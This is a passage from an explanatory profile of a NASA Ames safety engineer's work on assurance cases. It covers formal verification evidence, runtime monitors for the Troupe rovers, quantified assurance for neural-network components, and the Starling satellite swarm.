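- the FRETish version of R1 means the same as the English one, and FRET has translated it correctly;
- CoCoSim's results are trustworthy, including its translation of the design for Kind2;
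- the different models of the rover all describe the same design;
- CoCoSim's result for R1 is valid, given what it assumes about other components.

Engineers often attach a proof to a safety case as a single piece of evidence. These claims make it much clearer what else has to be true. But checking the claims took a lot of manual work. People had to compare the FRETish with the English, and the design in AdvoCATE with the Simulink, Kind2 and Event-B models. The team also had to enter some results by hand because the automatic import didn't always work.

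Bourbouh and colleagues admit they did much of this ad hoc. The safety and verification experts had to work closely together to identify assumptions that the tools' users normally leave unstated. That's manageable with four experts and an imaginary rover, but a real project may not have anyone who knows both the safety case and how the model checker works internally.

In *Guided Integration of Formal Verification in Assurance Cases* (2023), Šljivo, Denney and Menzies proposed a more systematic way to put formal proofs into assurance cases. Denney and Pai's earlier paper, *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, had turned the reasoning behind a verification tool into a reusable argument pattern that software could fill in with the tool's output. The 2023 method adds a specification of the tool.

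The specification lists the tool's inputs and outputs, what the tool assumes about the inputs and what it guarantees about the outputs. This is very close to a safety contract, except that it describes a verification tool instead of a component in a car or a wheel loader. Using the method involves four steps:

1. Someone who knows the tool writes its specification, leaving blanks for the details that change with each use.
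2. An engineer fills in the blanks for a particular verification task, using the specification as a guide to the tool's intended use.
3. AdvoCATE's users check that they have met the assumptions and that the guarantees hold.
4. Software fills in a general argument pattern, which engineers can adapt to the tool, and the result becomes part of the assurance case.

In the rover example, a specification for Kind2 could include the grid size as one of the blanks. An engineer who had checked a 4×4 grid would then get a claim about a 4×4 grid, making it clear that the proof doesn't support a claim about a warehouse.

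The paper's own example, which is harder than the rover, applies the method to two formal verification tools that check properties of neural networks for aircraft. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, so engineers can't check it by reading its rules. Verification tools for such networks tend to have restrictions, such as working only on networks built from certain mathematical functions. The method is meant to help non-expert users, who could easily miss a restriction like this.

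### Wrong models and bad arguments

A formal proof is about a model, and if the model is wrong, the proof may show very little about the machine. Better documentation can't remove this old problem. The verification tool could also have a bug. In the rover study, everything depended on the rover determining its position correctly, which the team couldn't prove. They said it needed physical testing.

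The 2023 method addresses problems with the tool better than problems with the model. It gives the tool's limitations a fixed place in the assurance case, where a reviewer can ask for evidence about them, and it can detect when an engineer uses the tool on the wrong kind of input. It can also record the assumption that a model matches the real system, but it can't ensure that the assumption is true, and an assumption that nobody thought of won't be in the specification. Graydon and Bate's complaint about component contracts applies here too.

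The argument around the proof can also be flawed. Rushby reports that researchers examined three industrial safety cases and found logical fallacies in all three, though this is a small sample.

A standard argument pattern that experts have checked should help engineers avoid some fallacies, such as leaving out a step or claiming more than the tool has shown. But any mistake in the pattern will appear in every case that uses it. The method also covers only the part of the argument about verification tools, so an engineer could use it perfectly and still write a fallacious argument about whether the list of hazards is complete, for example.

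A more basic objection is that formalising an assurance argument may not improve it enough to justify the cost. *Formal Assurance Arguments*, a paper on NASA's report server, raises this doubt, though it accepts that engineers can sometimes prove that code matches a formal specification. It also warns that formality might reduce the benefits of having an argument at all. The 2023 method partly avoids this objection, because it formalises the description of the tool and leaves a GSN argument for people to read. Whether reviewers find more mistakes in such an argument is an empirical question. Denney acknowledged in 2020 that he and Pai had experience of developing safety cases but not of evaluating them, and needed insight from the people who make the decisions.

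### Neural networks and the taxiing aircraft

The group's work on learning-enabled components, whose behaviour comes from machine learning, began as an attempt to quantify how much confidence a component deserves, rather than to prove that it always works. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2019), Erfan Asaadi, Denney and Pai considered the components that let autonomous vehicles perceive their surroundings, locate themselves, plan and steer. They wanted measurements that could support approval before use and then feed into an assurance case during operation.

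*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) extended the idea from single components to whole systems. Its example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a controller steers it back towards the line.

Their "assurance measure" is the probability that the aircraft stays within an allowed distance of the centreline. They calculate it with a probabilistic model of the whole system, which accounts for uncertainty in the network's estimates. The measure can change as the aircraft moves. If it falls too low, that is a reason for the system to slow down or stop, even if the aircraft is still within that distance.

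This is more useful during a taxi run than a laboratory test score because it concerns what the aircraft is about to do. But the number also comes from a model, so it could stay high while the aircraft drifts off the line if fog or an unfamiliar runway makes the network fail in a way that the model doesn't represent. A formal proof about the network, by contrast, can cover every input in a defined range but doesn't apply outside it. An assurance case can use both the measure and the proof, provided the argument is clear about which claim each one supports.

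The group has also worked on the hazards and certification of machine-learned components. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Denney and Pai, classifies the ways such components can contribute to hazards. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list evidence that the FAA and the aviation industry might require for neural networks that stop learning before they go into service. Developers would need to show, for instance, that their data represents the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that the network performs well enough during training, after training, and once engineers have converted it into the version that runs on the aircraft. Agogino and colleagues deliberately leave open how much evidence is enough, which is probably the hardest question for a regulator.

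Šljivo is not an author of any of these four publications. Pai, an author of all four, is best described as a colleague in the same group, and the bibliography site dblp listed no joint papers by the two as of May 2024. They do share one technical report that dblp doesn't include, *QUASAR*, which they wrote with Denney and R. Lee for the Air Force Research Laboratory in 2023. It covers quantifiable assurance cases for trusted autonomy, and its byline doesn't show who did which part. Šljivo's clearest contribution to the assurance of machine learning is therefore the 2023 method for using verification results about neural networks in an argument, rather than work on building or measuring the networks.

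## Assurance during operation: the Troupe rovers and the Starling satellites

Engineers usually finish an assurance case before a system goes into service, and some of its evidence later goes out of date. A sensor wears out, a software update changes how a robot drives, or the robot ends up somewhere dustier than the test site. The unchanged argument may then no longer be true.

The numbers in an assurance case are especially likely to be wrong because many of them start as guesses. If the case assumes that a safety barrier works 99 percent of the time but the barrier works only 95 percent of the time, five failures in 100 get through instead of one, and the resulting risk is five times the estimate.

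The Ames group's response is the dynamic assurance case, in which engineers keep re-evaluating some of the claims with data from the system in use. Asaadi, Denney, Menzies, Pai and Petroff had published a paper on dynamic assurance cases in 2020, so Šljivo didn't originate the idea at Ames. In their 2024 paper, Šljivo and colleagues proposed getting the data through the ground control system, the software that operators use to watch and command robots. Robots in remote places usually report to this software already, so it could also track the numbers in the assurance case.

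### How a rover gets its position wrong

They tried this on Troupe, an Ames project to develop a fleet of rovers that map their surroundings together. Each rover maps the obstacles in a different area and shares its map with the others. Šljivo also worked on the rovers themselves and was second author, after N. A. Benz, of a companion paper, *The Troupe System* (2024).

Every rover runs the same software, built on NASA's core Flight System (cFS), a set of reusable programs that exchange messages over a shared channel. A program called LOCIO works out the rover's position, which the navigation and mapping programs use. A wrong position could therefore make a rover hit an obstacle or leave it stuck, waiting for a reliable position. The error could presumably also misplace obstacles on a map that other rovers rely on.

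The position sensor is noisy, so the team uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines each new reading with a prediction based on earlier ones. In its simplest form:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the sensor is more reliable compared with the prediction. In an invented example, the filter predicts that the rover is 2 metres from a wall, the sensor reads 2.2 metres, and K is 0.25. The new estimate is 2.05 metres. But if the sensor reads 50 metres, the estimate jumps to 14 metres. The filter is good at smoothing out small errors, but a very large one can make its estimate badly wrong.

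The team had seen two kinds of large error on the rovers. Some readings fell outside a fixed limit. Others could be recognized as wrong only from the rover's speed, heading or pattern of movement, such as a jump it couldn't physically have made. The team added a control for each kind to stop bad readings before they reached the filter. LOCIO discards out-of-bounds values. Checks for impossible changes raise an "invalid location" flag, and LOCIO leaves flagged positions out of its average.

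In the bow-tie diagram for this hazard, the risk of a wrong position depends entirely on the Kalman filter and these two controls. The team initially estimated that each control would catch 99 percent of the large errors it was meant for. They give no data for this estimate, so it is a good one to check during operation.

### From the hazard to the operator's screen

The first step of the method is to choose "assurance measures", quantities that affect the estimated risk. For the wrong-position hazard, the measures concern how well the two controls work. Other examples include how often the system has detected a position error, how often a wrong position has made the rover perform worse, and how the error has changed over the last few seconds.

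Next, engineers write the related requirements in FRET, the NASA tool that turns restricted English into logic. One requirement concerns a quality score that comes with each position. The score can be "good", "low" or "critical", and a critical score has to recover to low within one second:

whenever pos_qf_critical LOCIO shall within 1 seconds satisfy pos_qf_low

In logical notation, this amounts to:

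G(critical ⇒ F[0,1] low)

G means "at every moment", and F[0,1] means "at some moment within the next second". Software running on a rover can't observe the future, so FRET also produces a version of the formula that refers only to the past. With that version, the software can report a failure once the second has passed.

FRET also has a simulator, where engineers can change the signals over time and see whether the requirement still holds. A useful test would be a score that jumps straight from critical to good. If "low" means exactly low, rather than low or better, this recovery would violate the formula.

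The third step is to generate runtime monitors, programs that check during operation whether the requirements are being met. Troupe uses two sets of tools for this:

- Ogma and Copilot turn a requirement into C code and package it as a cFS program. The code runs in predictable time with a fixed limit on memory, and a separate verifier can prove that it matches its specification.
- R2U2 checks requirements about software, sensors and the rover's behaviour. For example, if the rover has received a command to move forward, it should soon have a positive speed. If it doesn't, the current in the motors can help show whether a motor has failed or the wheels are spinning in dust.

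Both monitors read messages that the rover's programs already send, so engineers don't have to change those programs. The proof for Copilot's code is useful, but, as with the inspection rover, someone still has to decide whether the specification describes a dangerous error.

Finally, the rover sends the monitors' results to the ground, where OpenC3 Cosmos, the project's ground control software, displays them alongside the other data.

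### One rover on a table

The paper's experiment was small. One rover sat still on a table for a minute, then the team moved it around on the table for 30 seconds. They took it off the table and put it back, and later moved it away quickly and returned it after about 20 seconds.

As the team had expected, the Copilot monitor counted invalid locations when the position and speed estimates along one axis were unreasonable. R2U2 tracked whether the rover was moving, whether it was going too fast and whether it was on the table. Some of these results also appeared on live screens in Cosmos, which showed that the tools could turn a requirement into monitoring results on an operator's screen.

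The one-second requirement was tested much less. The sensor's quality score dropped below its optimal level of 70 percent at times when the rover moved, but after the startup period it never became low or critical. This is worrying because another monitor was finding impossible positions during the same test. An operator who watched only the quality score would have missed them.

The experiment did not involve a fleet, a mapping run or unknown terrain, and the team did not use its results to revise the 99 percent estimate. Cosmos was not connected to AdvoCATE, the group's assurance-case tool, so a person would have to update the assurance case if a bad number appeared on the screen. Šljivo and colleagues list this connection as future work, and suggest either feeding the data into the assurance case directly or having AdvoCATE generate the operators' screens.

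### What revising the estimate would look like

A simple way to revise the 99 percent figure is to treat it as if it came from a small amount of earlier experience, say 100 large errors of which the control caught 99. If the rovers then meet n more large errors and the control catches c of them, the new estimate is:

r = (99 + c) / (100 + n)

The counts below are invented, and the formula is a standard statistical one, not taken from the Troupe paper. Each row assumes 500 new errors.

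| Errors caught, out of 500 | Revised estimate | Errors getting through, compared with the original estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 499 | 99.7% | One third as many |
| 485 | 97.3% | 2.7 times as many |
| 450 | 91.5% | 8.5 times as many |

The drop from 99 to 97.3 percent in the middle row means that nearly three times as many large errors reach the Kalman filter.

Confirming the original figure would also take more data than a few minutes with a rover on a table can provide. Even if the control caught every error, the team would need to see about 300 of them to be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 99 percent.

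### Counting the errors that nobody catches

The table assumes that someone knows how many errors the control missed. But a monitor can only count the errors it detects. If it reports 485, it might have caught 99 percent of 490 errors or 90 percent of 539. A falling count is also ambiguous, since the sensor could be getting better or the monitor could be getting worse.

Šljivo and colleagues don't address this problem, which is the biggest gap in the method. One of their measures, a count of the times that a wrong position made the rover perform worse, would pick up some missed errors through their effects, such as a collision. But someone would have to trace each collision back to the wrong position, and the count would miss any error that happened to do no harm.

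The obvious solution is to record the rover's true position independently, for example with cameras above a test area. Engineers could also feed in false readings and count how many the control catches. Both are much easier in a laboratory than on another planet, and invented false readings may be easier to catch than ones that occur in operation.

Another way to estimate how many errors go undetected is to compare two monitors that look for the same errors. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one monitor catches 90 errors, a second catches 80, and 72 of these are the same errors. The first monitor caught 90 percent of the errors that the second caught, so its 90 errors are probably about 90 percent of the total, which would be about 100. Together the monitors caught 98, which leaves about two that both missed. This works only if the monitors miss errors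 independently. If a reflection off a metal wall causes both to miss the same errors, the real number could be much higher. The method wouldn't suit Troupe's two controls, because the team designed them to catch different errors.

Timing can also hide errors. R2U2 runs once a second on the rovers, to limit the extra load on their computers. Suppose the quality score becomes critical just after one check and stays critical for 1.8 seconds. If R2U2 reads only the latest score at each check, it will get one critical score followed by an acceptable one, and the rover will appear to have recovered in time.

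### From rovers to satellites

Šljivo's current mission, according to Klix.ba, is Starling, a group of four small satellites run from Ames and operating since July 2023. They are CubeSats, a standard type built from units about 10 centimetres across, and each has its own propulsion. *Starling Formation-Flying Optical Experiment* (2024) lists four technologies the mission is meant to advance: decision-making, communication, planning and carrying out manoeuvres, and navigation. The purpose is to let a swarm of spacecraft work with little help from the ground, which matters most when commands take minutes or hours to arrive.

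The decision-making software is called Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy (DSA). In *The Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy (DSA)*, Adams and Frank (2024) explain how it worked in its first test, a study of plasma in the upper atmosphere. Each Starling satellite measures the plasma using signals from GPS satellites. Between 10 and 20 GPS satellites are usually in view, but the team limited each Starling satellite to a few, such as four, so that the software would have to choose.

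The best choice depends on where the swarm is. Near the equator, the satellites spread out their measurements to cover as many GPS signals as possible. Near the poles, they look for small, short-lived patches of dense plasma. A satellite that enters a patch reports which GPS satellites it is using, so the others can start observing before they reach the patch.

The swarm has no leader. Once a second, each satellite takes a new measurement and broadcasts it by radio to the others. All four then have the same information, and the software on each works out what to observe next. If one satellite's radio link fails, the network reroutes messages between the remaining satellites.

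NASA describes the test as the first fully distributed autonomous operation of multiple spacecraft. The DSA experiments met their success criteria in March 2024, and an extended mission began that October. NASA then tested automatic maintenance, including correcting faults and passing software updates between satellites. In September 2025, NASA reported that over the summer the team had also let the satellites turn on their own radios when they detected a spike in plasma density.

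The latest experiment, FALCON, lets a satellite find its position without GPS. It uses the satellite's star-tracking cameras to spot other spacecraft and debris, and matches them to a catalogue of about 20,000 objects. NASA reported in August 2026 that FALCON also improved the known orbits of more than 200 of those objects in three days, without help from operators. The mission will now continue until at least 2028, according to Space.com's *NASA satellites ace world's 1st 'lost-in-space' GPS-free navigation experiment*.

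These changes show why an argument approved before launch can go out of date. The satellites now run different software from what they launched with, and it controls more of the hardware. A bad manoeuvre in a crowded orbit could cause a collision. DSA runs on cFS, as the Troupe rovers do, so the kind of monitor that Šljivo and colleagues generated for Troupe could in principle run on Starling. NASA's articles about the mission describe what the software can do, but don't discuss its assurance case or mention monitors of this kind.

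### What Šljivo does on Starling

Public information about his part in the mission shows only that he belongs to the team. The NASA articles don't mention him. He also isn't one of the seven people who wrote the paper on DSA's first tests in orbit (Adams, Frank and colleagues, *Advancing Autonomy in Distributed Space Systems*), so he shouldn't get credit for designing that software or for its early results.

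Nathan Benz, whom NASA named in 2025 as project manager of the extended Starling mission, is probably the N. A. Benz who wrote the Troupe paper with Šljivo.

His employer in 2026 is less certain. Klix says he works at NASA, but he may still work for the contractor KBR, since the 2019 announcement of his move didn't mention KBR either.

Starling orbits the Earth, and its connection to a Moon landing is indirect. NASA hopes that similar swarms will one day provide navigation and communications for astronauts on the Moon, and the DSA team has simulated such a network on computers on the ground. The simulation is useful preparation, but it isn't documented work on a flight in Artemis, NASA's programme of crewed missions to the Moon. The Klix article goes further than this evidence. According to its headline, Šljivo and his team are working on technology that will return people to the Moon, and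 its keywords include the Artemis II mission.

### The price of safety

Up-to-date estimates also matter when putting numbers on risk and on the value of a human life, which Šljivo told Klix was a hard part of safety engineering. Suppose a company runs delivery robots with a control like Troupe's. It estimates that the control catches 99 percent of large position errors and that the rest will cause 0.01 deaths a year. If the company values preventing a death at $10 million, it should be willing to spend up to $100,000 a year to eliminate the risk. If operating data then show that the control catches only 97.3 percent, the expected deaths rise to 0.027 a year and the justified spending to $270,000.

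Monitoring can improve the estimate of risk, but it can't determine what a life is worth or how much risk is acceptable. Someone has to decide the acceptable level of risk before a dynamic assurance case can be much use to a regulator. Šljivo and colleagues argue that engineers can't estimate these measures only once, at design time, for a system whose behaviour and surroundings change. This implies that a single approval before launch isn't enough. They suggest that a rover's decision-making software could use the monitors' results to plan for problems, but they don't set a level at which a claim fails and the rover has to stop.
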